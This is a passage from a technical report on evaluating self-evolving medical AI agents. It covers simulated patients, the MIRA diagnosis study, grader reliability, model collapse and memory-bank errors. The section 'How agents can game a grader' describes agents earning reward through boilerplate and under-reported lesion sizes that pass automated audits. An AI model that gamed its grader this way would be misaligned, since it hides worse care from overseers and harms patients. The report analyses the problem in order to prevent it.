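The largest direct comparison of simulated and real users in this report comes from outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test of agents that handle customer requests. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did. In the equation above, easy users add to the patient-simulator error and generous feedback adds to the grader error, so both raise the score.

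*Lost in Simulation* (2026) suggests that simulated users overstate agents' success on some tasks and understate it on others, so developers can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount. On the hardest tasks, agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On moderately difficult tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but only 39.0% with people. Such an error misleads a learning agent because it changes which behaviour looks worth keeping.

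Neither experiment involved patients, and sick people might differ from simulated ones in other ways. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which examines moral reasoning about healthcare decisions, found that language models could reliably imitate people at some stages of their thinking but systematically differed from them on the consequential decisions. Many patient outcomes depend on such decisions, including whether to go to hospital tonight or wait until Monday, and whether to keep taking a drug that makes the patient feel sick. If a simulated patient makes these choices differently from a real one, the simulated outcome will be wrong even when the advice is excellent.

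Developers sometimes ask clinicians to rate how realistic a simulated conversation is. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, explains why these ratings are hard to interpret. Clinicians may know how people talk in therapy, but people tend to address chatbots much more directly, so it isn't clear what the conversation should be compared with. *VERA-MH* also warns that simulated users may reproduce harmful stereotypes rather than the complexity of real people, especially when a persona combines several identities. Stereotyped simulations would give a doctor agent textbook patients and could leave out people with atypical clots.

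*Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) reported that its patient simulator answered more like human patients than earlier simulators did, and suggested that it could replace human participants in some medical training. But a simulator can improve on earlier ones and still not be accurate enough to choose between two policies. The paper's measurements separated models well when their performance differed greatly, but less well when it was similar. Self-evolving agents usually face the harder case, because they have to compare themselves with slightly older versions of themselves.

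EvoPatient shows how a simulator's purpose affects what its scores mean. Du and colleagues built 5,000 patient profiles with different families, education, finances and personalities, and drew on more than 20,000 medical cases. They scored the patient agent's answers partly by relevance, comparing each answer with the question using the kind of text similarity that Agent Hospital uses to retrieve old cases. This measure favours patients who stick to the point. A real patient asked about her breathing might talk about her daughter's wedding in Australia before mentioning that she flew home yesterday. Her answer would probably score badly for relevance, even though a long flight raises the risk of a clot.

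That is acceptable in a tool meant to give medical students consistent practice, since students should all face the same patient. It becomes a problem if developers treat the score as evidence that the patient is realistic. Du and colleagues warn that people may overestimate how well such agents can replace human actors. Without detailed instructions, they write, the agents may act like "answering machines" that sound like patients but don't behave like them.

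Newer simulators include more varied patients. Zhu and colleagues describe SynthAgent, whose patients have several illnesses at once and different personalities and social circumstances, and PatientSim, which has 37 personas based on hospital records. This variety should help, but only if the unusual patients resemble real ones and appear about as often as they do in a clinic. In the clot example, developers would need data from real patients showing roughly how many clots are atypical and how those patients present.

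### MIRA and the charted diagnosis

Developers can replay the records of real patients instead of inventing patients. A team led by Jakob Kather at TU Dresden tested an agent called MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) this way in a *Nature* paper published in June 2026. The paper doesn't describe a self-evolving loop, but such a loop could learn from the same cases and scores.

MIRA works in a sealed, virtual health record system. It questions a patient played by a second agent, orders tests, interprets the results and writes a treatment plan, choosing from more than 85,000 options. The second agent answers from the history in the real patient's notes. The published peer reviews of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) put the number of cases at 574, all from the MIMIC-IV database. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*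 reports that MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of them. On a subset of 311 cases, MIRA scored 87.8%, four experienced specialists scored 78.1%, and a mixed group of residents and specialists scored 71.1%.

"Correct" here means that MIRA's diagnosis matched the one the hospital recorded at discharge. This is a better reference than a diagnosis invented by a language model, because doctors reached it by examining a real person. But it favours agreement with those doctors. If the hospital missed a patient's clot and recorded asthma, an agent that suspected the clot would be marked wrong. The agent also could not confirm the clot with a test that the original doctors had not performed, because the system returned "N/A" for any such test. Every pulmonary embolism in the dataset is one that the hospital found, so the 88.9% does not measure how well MIRA finds clots that hospitals miss.

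The team's case selection also made diagnosis easier. It excluded patients with ambiguous diagnoses and included only eight diseases. At first, every patient had needed hospital admission. After the reviewers objected, the team added 80 cases to test whether MIRA could tell who needed admission and who could go home. The Decoder reports that it missed nobody who needed to stay. One reviewer said that the discharge diagnosis, used as the reference, may depend on information that nobody had when the patient arrived, so judging the agent against it can be too harsh as well as too generous.

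The charted diagnosis does not show whether MIRA's treatment would have worked. Specialists who did not know whether a plan came from MIRA or a physician found no dangerous drug interactions, no wrong doses for patients with damaged kidneys and no risky painkiller prescriptions. This is valuable evidence about mistakes that reviewers can see in a written plan, but no patient received MIRA's treatment, and the recorded outcome followed the hospital's own treatment. TU Dresden (2026) accurately describes the study as "retrospective simulations". The team also acknowledges that MIRA's recommendations departed from best practice for a small share of patients.

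A reviewer called the patient agent a "perfect historian". Doctors write discharge summaries after they know what was wrong, and turn a confusing illness into a coherent story. A patient agent that answers from such a summary is likely to describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person in an emergency department would. The team responded with 933 audits of the patient agent and with attempts to trick it into revealing information. MIRA's performance also held up when the patient spoke only French or German or was unusually anxious. The reviewer accepted this as good evidence of robustness but still said that only a trial with real patients could remove the limitation.

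The peer reviews also describe a grading error. In an early version of the study, MIRA matched 94.6% of the medications that patients were already taking when they were admitted, while physicians matched 5.1%. The developers had instructed MIRA to list every drug, but physicians often wrote "continue home meds", a normal medical shorthand that the scoring counted as no match. After the team gave credit for the phrase, a new group of board-certified physicians differed from the records in 11.5% of decisions. Some of those differences may be good alternatives, since hospitals have their own preferred drugs. An agent that learned from the original score would have been heavily rewarded for writing longer lists rather than for prescribing better drugs.

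The first version's scoring of procedures had a similar weakness, because it gave credit for each one that matched the record but took nothing off for unnecessary ones. OpenHospital's precision score has the opposite fault, because it penalises unnecessary tests but ignores missing ones. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the records, compared with 34.6% for the physicians. One reviewer suggested that an agent that is more accurate because it orders more tests may just be more expensive. The team showed that the extra requests were only for blood tests, not scans, which reduces the concern about harm but does not remove the one about cost.

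Google's AMIE study, which appeared in *Nature* at the same time, used human actors as patients. Specialists rated AMIE's first-visit plan appropriate in 95% of 100 cases, compared with 72% for 21 primary care physicians. Actors can be vague or upset in ways that language models playing patients often aren't, but they don't have the disease, so the consultations were still partly simulated. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, told reporters that many of AMIE's advantages were in the "precision and completeness of plans" rather than in clear differences in clinical correctness.

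### How agents can game a grader

Completeness is easy to reward, but an agent could fake it with boilerplate reports like those Zhu and colleagues describe. Under-reported lesions are harder to notice. Suppose a lesion grows from 12 to 18 millimetres, but the agent reports 10 millimetres both times. The record looks more consistent but hides the growth. Even the safest follow-up interval can harm a patient who needs a biopsy this week rather than a follow-up scan.

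This can happen without any intent on the agent's part, because the update procedure keeps what scored well, and empty phrases score well. Zhu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and do not measure how often they occur in medical agents, though they mention earlier work that found this kind of reward hacking in object detection. They warn that a gamed score could pass every automated audit while care gets worse, and that the harm might go unnoticed until someone analyses patient outcomes months later.

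### Agreement between graders and physicians

If a grader's verdicts match those of physicians, its errors should be small, at least for the kind of answers they both saw. The most relevant evidence comes from the MIRA team. Reviewers had objected that at least five graders based on GPT-4o were scoring an agent based on the same model family, and that the team had checked only one of them against human judgement. The team then had a board-certified physician review every step that relied on a model grader. These steps covered diagnoses, guideline adherence, procedures and medications. The team reports very high agreement on all four, and found no tendency for the mistakes to favour either MIRA or the human physicians. The second finding matters more than the overall agreement rate, because errors that affect both equally don't change which scores higher.

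These were mostly tasks in which the grader compared an answer with a written record. Agreement is likely to be harder when the grader has to judge quality. Du and colleagues asked both GPT-4 and people with medical training to compare EvoPatient's answers with those of other methods. On ordinary questions, both preferred EvoPatient to every alternative. But against a method that showed the model two example answers, GPT-4 chose EvoPatient in 55% of comparisons and called 32% draws, while the human judges chose it in 29% and called 64% draws. GPT-4 picked the same winner overall, but it gave credit for differences that people with medical training mostly did not see. An agent learning from GPT-4's grades would keep changing itself to gain points for those differences.

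The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of evaluator. *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for psychiatric consultations, tested 12 language models, 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees. On five objective measures of competence, the experts beat the strongest medical model by an average of 37 percentage points and the trainees beat it by 27. On subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54), appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96) and expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), while the experts scored higher for interviewing and note quality. A developer who trained an agent on the ratings for rigour and treatment could conclude that it had nothing to learn from psychiatrists, even though it was far behind them on the objective measures.

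Physicians sometimes disagree with each other. During the Kenyan tests in *SIM-UT*, a chatbot sent a simulated user with vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care. The evaluation team scored this as one level too low, but the clinical lead called it a miss. An automatic grader has to apply one of these verdicts, and the choice affects what an agent learns. If the grader treats the answer as nearly right, the agent has little reason to change it, whereas avoiding a miss should take priority over almost everything else.

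Developers can reduce this kind of ambiguity by having physicians write down what a good answer contains. HealthBench includes 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Zhu and colleagues recommend basing rewards on checkable criteria like these, citing recent findings of disagreement between model graders and clinicians. They also describe a method that uses automatically generated criteria both to train agents and to evaluate them. Reusing the criteria is efficient, but it makes the evaluation less informative because an agent that has learned to exploit a gap in them will get credit for it again in the test.

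A grader's high agreement with physicians can also fall as the agent learns. Suppose a grader agrees with physicians on 95 of 100 answers, and the other five are confident but wrong diagnoses of asthma that it accepts. Because these answers score well, the agent starts giving them more often, until it wrongly diagnoses asthma in 40 of every 100 patients. If the grader accepts all 40 and still judges the other answers correctly, it now agrees with physicians only 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer who checked the grader before learning would have to check it again afterwards. The MIRA team's figures come from an agent that was not learning from those graders, so they cannot show what would happen if it were.

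### What combined checks and audits can do

Zhu and colleagues propose two remedies for gaming. One is to combine several kinds of check, so that an agent that games one loses points on another. The other is to have people regularly review high-scoring cases to confirm that the care was good.

Combining checks should work well when the checks fail in different ways. A report full of boilerplate would pass the completeness check but fail a check on whether its conclusion follows from its findings. If a surgeon removes the under-reported lesion, the pathologist can measure it. But adding more checks of the same kind helps much less. Suppose a developer averages $k$ graders whose errors each have a variance of $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. The variance of the average error is:

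$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

Averaging the scores of four graders cuts the error variance to a quarter if their errors are unrelated, but only to about 63% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of graders can bring the variance below half. Graders from one model family may well share many of their errors. Checks for completeness, consistency and guideline adherence can all be run on the agent's own report, so a wrong diagnosis like the woman's asthma can pass all of them.

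The checks that are hardest to fake are also the slowest. An agent that updates itself every night would learn from the quick checks many times before the first slow result could correct it. Combining the checks is therefore most useful if the developer also limits how much the agent can change before the slow results come in.

Physicians who audit cases can notice kinds of gaming that nobody thought to check for, but they may review too few cases to find any. If one in every 100 high-scoring cases is gamed, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and it takes about 300 cases to raise the chance to 95%. The physician also has to recognise the problem. Boilerplate is obvious to anyone who reads a few reports in a row, but an under-reported lesion is visible only to someone who opens the scan and measures it again. The woman with the missed clot might look like a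 routine asthma patient to any physician who had only her file, so an audit would need to include what happened to her after she left.

The evidence that these remedies work in a learning loop is thin. Zhu and colleagues recommend them but report no experiment showing that the remedies reduced gaming. The MIRA reviews show that outside physicians and critical readers can find serious flaws in a fixed scoring system, including one that gave physicians a score of 5.1% for a sensible decision. *SIM-UT* reports using simulated conversations to find unsafe behaviour, then reducing it by adding explicit rules and changing how the system directed users. It recommends rechecking these fixes whenever the underlying model changes, and it describes live monitoring as still necessary because some failures will reach real users. A direct test would run the same self-evolving agent twice, once with a single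 grader and once with combined checks and regular audits. Physicians who did not know which version was which would then compare the two on patients whose outcomes were already verified.

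## How training on its own output removes rare diseases

A disease can disappear from a self-evolving system's output even when its grader marks every case correctly. This can happen when developers train a model's weights on cases or reports written by the model or an earlier version of it. They use this material, as they use simulated patients, because real records are hard to get. The loss of rare and varied content over many rounds of such training is called model collapse.

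### One round of the loop

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 real reports on breathless patients, 20 of which describe a pulmonary embolism. A developer trains a model on them and has it write 1,000 new reports. If the model has learned the frequencies well, about 20 of the new reports will describe an embolism, though there might be 14 or 27 by chance. The developer then discards the reports whose wording the model assigned a low probability, because these contain more nonsense, and trains the next model on the rest.

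The confidence filter removes a larger share of embolism reports than of others because the model has seen few embolisms. If it keeps 90% of the reports on common conditions but only 40% of those on embolisms, each round multiplies the ratio of embolisms to other conditions by 4/9. About 9 in 1,000 reports describe an embolism after one round, and about 1 in 2,800 after five. Generating more reports doesn't help, because the filter removes the same share of them. These numbers are invented, but any filter that favours familiar cases has this effect.

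The settings used to generate text can have a similar effect, even if the developer never filters the output. One setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each word is, and values below 1 make likely words even more likely. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on its predecessor's output. Errors on text like the original training data grew faster when the output was generated at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

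### Why rare events go first

The best-known account of this process is a *Nature* paper. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They trace both to errors that build up over the rounds:

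- **Too few samples.** A finite set of reports can leave out a rare disease by chance. Only this error disappears as the number of samples becomes infinite.
- **Too simple a model.** A model that fits a single bell curve to the ages of patients with a disease of children and the very old will invent middle-aged patients.
- **Imperfect training.** The training procedure may favour some patterns over others, even with unlimited data.

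They then tested a language model with 125 million parameters, very small by current standards, on text from Wikipedia. Each version continued passages from the original text, and the next version trained on those continuations. The team measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. After training on real text, the model scored 34. With no original text in later rounds, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team mixed a random 10% of the original text into every round, the model got only slightly worse.

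The sampling error alone is enough to remove a rare disease. If a disease occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the probability that a fresh sample of 1,000 contains none is:

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model learns only from that sample, it cannot recover a disease that the sample lacks. If the sample contains $k$ cases, the next sample of 1,000 will miss the disease with a probability of about $e^{-k}$. Working through the possible values of $k$ round by round gives:

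| Rounds of sampling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the disease has gone | 37% | 53% | 63% | 69% | 73% | 84% |

If the developer had instead drawn five separate samples of 1,000 from real patients and kept them all, the chance of having no case of the disease would have been under 1%. The loop loses the disease because each round depends on the one before. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the rounds continue indefinitely, a single kind of case eventually takes over, so a disease that starts at 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of disappearing.

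This calculation assumes that the model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly and has no other information. A real language model has usually been trained on text about the disease already, which might slow the loss, but a confidence filter or a low temperature would speed it up.

A developer who looks only at totals could easily miss the loss. If 100 diseases each occur in 1 of 1,000 cases, together they make up a tenth of the data. After five rounds, about 73 of them have disappeared, but the other 27 have become nearly four times as common on average, so the group still makes up about a tenth of the data.

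Average accuracy also hides the loss of a single disease. On a test of 1,000 real patients, a disease that affects one of them can change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the model gets 90% right, the score's standard error is about 0.95 points, so the change is too small to distinguish from sampling error. If the newest model also writes the test cases, the lost disease probably isn't in the test. Yet a health system that sees 50,000 such patients a year would see about 50 with the disease. Only a test set with enough rare cases would reveal the problem.

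### When the majority answer becomes the label

Another way to learn without labels is to ask a model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. In test-time reinforcement learning, the training program rewards each attempt that matches the majority and adjusts the weights accordingly. This works well when the model is usually right. With two possible answers and 15 independent attempts, each right with probability $p$, the majority is correct with probability:

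$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}p^k(1-p)^{15-k}$$

This is about 79% for a question the model gets right 60% of the time and about 21% for one it gets right 40% of the time. With 101 attempts, these figures are about 98% and 2%.

In the invented clinic, 10 of the 20 patients with a clot have typical symptoms and 10 have atypical ones. Suppose the model recognises a typical clot 60% of the time and an atypical one 40% of the time. On average, it finds 6 typical clots and 4 atypical ones. It then trains on its majority answers until its accuracy matches theirs, and finds about 8 typical clots and 2 atypical ones. After another round of voting and training, it finds nearly all the typical clots and almost none of the atypical ones. The total is still about 10, but the woman whose clot looked like asthma now has almost no chance of a correct diagnosis, because the model's error on patients like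 her has become entrenched.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two errors in majority-vote labels. In the first, the model usually gives the right answer but happens to give the wrong one in most of the sampled attempts. The probability of this error falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows. In the second, the model usually gives the wrong answer. More attempts make that label more stable but no more correct, and the developer generally can't detect the mistake without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

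Real diagnoses have more than two possible answers, which reduces the harm somewhat. *TRUER* (2026), which proposes a way of correcting such rewards, describes a "lucky hit" effect. Suppose 6 of 15 attempts diagnose asthma, 5 pneumonia and 4 a clot, and the patient has a clot. The program wrongly rewards asthma and wrongly gives the clot no reward, but it correctly gives pneumonia none. Five of the 15 rewards are therefore correct even though the label is wrong, but asthma is still the only diagnosis that gains.

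Experiments on mathematics problems show both the benefit and the harm. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports that majority voting raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained models, across seven models and five benchmarks. But *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training on three small models. Before training, the models could reliably solve 44.5% of the problems. They learned to solve only another 0.7%, while their accuracy fell on 21.6%.

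An average can hide this. The weakest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved its average accuracy on 500 problems from 43.9% to 52.1%, but got worse at 53.8% of them. Among the problems it ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never by the last third of training. A stronger model got worse at only 0.8% of the same 500 problems because it already got most of them right. A doctor agent built on a strong model may therefore do well overall but still perform like a weak model on diseases it rarely sees. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems.

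Lin and colleagues found that the majority answer often switches back and forth between rounds before a wrong answer becomes dominant, a warning sign that can be detected without labels. By reducing or skipping updates on such problems and giving minority answers a small reward, they cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% in the weakest model. This protects correct answers that still get many votes, but it helps much less with a disease that the model almost never suggests, because the majority answer may never switch.

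None of these experiments involved patients. But mathematics problems, unlike most medical data, have known answers, so researchers could see which problems the vote got wrong.

### A test on medical records and images

Researchers at the National University of Singapore, Harvard and elsewhere tested model collapse on medical data in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). They first trained models on real records. These models wrote synthetic records, which became the only training data for the next generation, and so on for four rounds. Each generation started from the same general-purpose model, so any damage came from the data rather than from too much training.

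The largest text experiment used 216,307 chest X-ray reports and GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. By the fourth round, the vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and the sampled reports mentioned no masses, nodules or fractures. In a separate experiment on 790 varied clinical notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222.

A newer model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, failed differently. Its vocabulary more than tripled, which would look like an improvement in a routine check of diversity. But many of the new words had nothing to do with medicine, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma, which matter for choosing a treatment, became 78.5% less frequent.

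The most clinically important experiment used 9,781 real chest X-rays in every training round but replaced their reports with ones written by an earlier model. The model's average detection rate for five serious findings fell from about 80% to 8%. The rate of "no acute findings" reports for X-rays that showed a serious problem rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the harm came mainly from omissions, which are harder for a busy doctor to notice.

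The paper lists collapsed lungs among the findings that vanish, but also states that the last model reported them in 95.2% of X-rays. This contradiction makes its evidence on that condition hard to use, though the loss of the other findings is consistent across several measures.

Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries to an acceptable standard without knowing which generation of the model had written each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from the generation trained on real summaries, and an average of 87.6% from the two latest generations. The model's summaries were therefore poor even before it learned from its own output. The main experiments added no real records after the start, which is harsher than anything a hospital is likely to do. They show how a loop fails when nothing corrects it, but they don't measure how quickly an ordinary hospital's records would decay.

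### Three remedies

He and colleagues tested three remedies with GPT-2 and X-ray reports: mixing in real reports, writing more synthetic ones, and filtering for quality. After four rounds, they measured how well each model predicted real reports.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original model, trained on real reports | about 5.4 |
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
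| Synthetic reports only, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Most of the recovery came from the first 25% of real reports. Writing more synthetic reports did not help. The paper concludes that it made the results worse, but that conclusion is less certain because the score of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209.0.

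The filter barely changed perplexity, but it kept the density of medical terms at 64.7% of the original level, compared with 48.8% for an unfiltered mix. Its design is worth copying because it kept synthetic reports that resembled real ones but favored real reports that were unlike the rest, which are more likely to describe rare conditions. A confidence filter instead favors typical reports.

Good perplexity doesn't guarantee that a model represents every group of patients. When the team generated chest X-rays instead of text, training on 25% real images distorted the patients' ages as much as training on none. The share of men rose from 53.2% to 69.5% with purely synthetic training, but was 52.6% with a half-real mix. The team suggests that at least 50% to 75% of the training data may need to be real, but adds that the right share probably depends on the task.

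### What keeping the original data can prevent

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments made collapse look inevitable because they discarded the old data after each round. They compared this with adding each new synthetic set to the original data and all earlier synthetic sets. For language models trained on children's stories, errors rose when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. Models of drug molecules also remained roughly stable when data accumulated.

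They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let $d$ be the number of input variables, $T$ the number of samples added in each round, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. After $n$ rounds, the expected error is:

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n
\qquad
E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

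With replacement, each round adds the same amount of squared error. With accumulation, the new data in round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error as the first round did. After ten rounds, the squared error is 10 times its first-round value with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that value.

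This is strong evidence against the idea that any use of synthetic data eventually ruins a model. But "collapse" here means that average error grows without limit, and a model can avoid that while losing rare details. In the team's experiment on images of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several competing definitions of model collapse. A more useful one for a doctor agent is "coverage collapse", in which a model handles common cases but fails on rare ones.

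Accumulation also dilutes the original data. If a hospital starts with one case of a disease in 1,000 real records and adds nine synthetic sets of 1,000 without it, the disease falls to 1 case in 10,000. The case is still in the data, but it has much less influence on what the model learns. *Position* (2026), a paper on languages with little training data, similarly argues that the most catastrophic collapse is often an artefact of experiments that unrealistically replace all the data, but that generated text can still crowd out small groups.

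Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues from a simplified mathematical model that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data remains high enough. Fixing that share keeps synthetic data from diluting the real data, but neither result shows what share is safe for a particular rare disease. A developer could reserve a minimum number of real cases for each disease instead of relying on an overall percentage.

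### Diseases and treatments that the old data lack

Gerstgrasser and colleagues measure error against the same distribution that produced the original data. The true relationship in their regression never changes, so the original data remain reliable. Medicine does change, and although keeping the original data can preserve what doctors have already recorded, those records contain no cases of diseases that appear later. For example, the X-ray reports in the contamination study date from 2011 to 2016, so a hospital that kept every one of them would still have no case of COVID-19, which appeared in 2019.

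Old data can also keep a model from recommending a new treatment. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records in which doctors prescribed drug A. A trial then shows that drug B saves more lives, and doctors prescribe it to the next 500 patients. A model that copies the prescribing pattern in all 10,500 records will recommend drug A about 95% of the time. Model collapse does not cause this error, since every record is real. The developer has to give the old prescriptions less weight while keeping old descriptions of rare diseases that are still accurate.

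Solving both problems requires fresh data from real patients. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the effect of adding new real data in each round to future work. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that models need continued access to data that language models did not write. A paper by He and colleagues recommends permanent labels on AI-generated content in medical records, since a developer can't set aside real data without knowing which records are real.

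Even then, collecting enough fresh data takes time. For a new disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, a hospital needs about 3,000 new patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A model will usually need many more cases than that to learn the disease. If the system updates itself after every 1,000 patients, more than a third of its updates will include no cases.

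## How errors persist in memory, tools and code

Freezing a model's weights protects it from the collapse that training on its own output can cause, but a doctor agent's answers can still change as its memory bank, the store of past cases and rules that it consults, grows:

$$y = f_w\big(x,\; R(x, M_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's description, $w$ is the set of weights, $M_t$ is the memory bank after $t$ cases, $R$ is the procedure that picks a few entries from it, and $y$ is the agent's answer. A little retrieved text can change $y$. In one check of prompts from *MedEvoEval*, the benchmark for evolving doctor agents, retrieved memories made up only 15.9% of the characters.

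### One false rule

In this invented example, a simulated patient is a 23-year-old student who becomes breathless before an exam. Her oxygen level is normal, she has no risk factors for a blood clot, and the case file lists the diagnosis as a panic attack. The doctor agent reassures her and gets full marks. A language model then condenses the case into a rule for the memory bank: "If young and anxious, reassure."

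The agent treated this patient correctly, and the grader was right to reward it. The summary introduces the error by leaving out the normal oxygen level and the absence of risk factors, which made reassurance safe. Short rules make such omissions likely, and the rules in *MedEvoEval* have a median length of 128 characters.

The next patient is 26, takes the contraceptive pill, and has a clot in her lung. She is frightened because she can't breathe. The retrieval program searches for stored text that shares words with her description, and it returns the rule because she is young and anxious. The rule doesn't mention the pill, which raises her risk of a clot. The agent reassures her and sends her home.

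Whether the agent learns from this mistake depends on the feedback. If the simulator includes young, anxious patients with clots, the case file exposes the mistake and the agent can store a correction. If only older patients in the simulator have clots, the rule never fails there. In a clinic that doesn't follow up with its patients, the rule's failures go unnoticed, as with the woman whose clot looked like asthma.

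Suppose 200 of the 1,000 breathless patients in the invented clinic are young and anxious, and 2 of them have a clot. The agent follows a rule of reassuring such patients, so it reassures all 200. If the two with clots go to another hospital, the clinic's files show 200 successes. Even with perfect follow-up, the rule would have a 99% success rate, so a program that kept every rule with a rate above 95% would keep this one. The rule looks bad only when compared with an alternative, such as checking for risk factors before reassuring anyone, which might have found both clots.

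If the agent also stores each apparent success of the rule, its memory bank soon holds records of 200 reassured patients. Retrieval shows the agent only the few closest entries, so these cases can displace a warning about clots. If an engineer later deletes the rule, the cases remain, and the agent can relearn the rule from them.

### Five hundred old cases and 200 new ones

*MedEvoEval* measured how a growing memory affects a doctor agent's performance. A program converted Chinese medical exam questions into outpatient consultations. The doctor agent starts with a brief complaint and has up to ten actions to question the patient, order up to three tests, and give a diagnosis and plan. The doctor and the patient both run on Qwen-Turbo, a language model from Alibaba, and the doctor's weights never change. Kimi-K2.5, from a different model family, scores the result from 0 to 1 against a reference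 answer and writes lessons into the memory bank. The diagnosis counts for 50% of the score, the supporting evidence for 30%, and the plan for 20%.

The agent went through the same 500 cases four times, first without memory and then with a bank that kept growing.

| Pass | Memory bank at the start | Average score | Diagnoses with full marks | Actions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switched off | 0.246 | 9.2% | 6.13 |
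| 2 | Empty | 0.261 | 13.6% | 6.32 |
| 3 | 1,500 entries | 0.377 | 27.6% | 5.70 |
| 4 | 3,000 entries | 0.430 | 34.2% | 5.38 |

Most of the rise from 0.246 to 0.430 came when the agent met cases that were already in its memory. The memory bank held an average of three entries from each case by the third pass and six by the fourth, written by a model that had seen the reference answer. The agent could therefore improve by recognising a case.

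The second pass is more informative because most of the cases were still new to the memory, and the score rose by only 0.015. Even on the last 100 cases of that pass, when the memory already held more than 1,000 entries, the agent scored 0.252, compared with 0.231 on the same cases without memory. *MedEvoEval* acknowledges that the later gains reflect both repeated exposure and accumulated memory, and the four passes cannot separate the two effects.

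A further test used 200 cases the agent had never seen, and compared having no memory with starting from the full memory bank built in the earlier passes. With seven measures, there is a good chance that at least one will appear to improve by luck, so the analysis applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. A corrected p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

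| Measure on new cases | Without memory | With memory | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.335 | 0.385 | 0.370 |
| Composite utility | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.017 |
| Actions per case | 6.65 | 5.73 | below 0.001 |
| Tests per case | 1.31 | 1.36 | 0.711 |
| Diagnoses with full marks | 26.0% | 29.5% | 0.711 |
| Cases scoring at least 0.7 | 18.0% | 25.5% | 0.200 |
| Diagnoses not rated dangerous | 56.5% | 63.5% | 0.370 |

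Only the reduction in actions and the rise in composite utility survived the correction. Composite utility rewards a good score and subtracts the cost of reaching it:

$$U = 0.6S - 0.2\,\frac{T}{10} - 0.1\,\frac{E}{3} - 0.1R$$

Here $S$ is the score, $T$ is the number of actions, $E$ is the number of tests ordered, and $R$ is the share of those tests that returned no result. Memory raised $U$ by 0.048. About 0.018 of this came from fewer actions and about 0.030 from the higher score, but the gain in score alone was not statistically significant after the correction. The best-supported finding for new patients is therefore that consultations were shorter by nearly one action.

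Shorter consultations are an improvement if the agent dropped useless questions. But the rule "if young and anxious, reassure" would also shorten consultations, and it would harm only 2 of the 200 patients it applied to. The most important measure for safety is the share of diagnoses that the grader did not rate as dangerous. That share rose by seven percentage points, which could be chance, and the grader still rated 36.5% of the diagnoses made with memory as dangerous.

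The agent also kept learning during the test. It added to its memory as it worked through the 200 cases, so in later cases it could use lessons that the grader had written with access to the answers to earlier ones.

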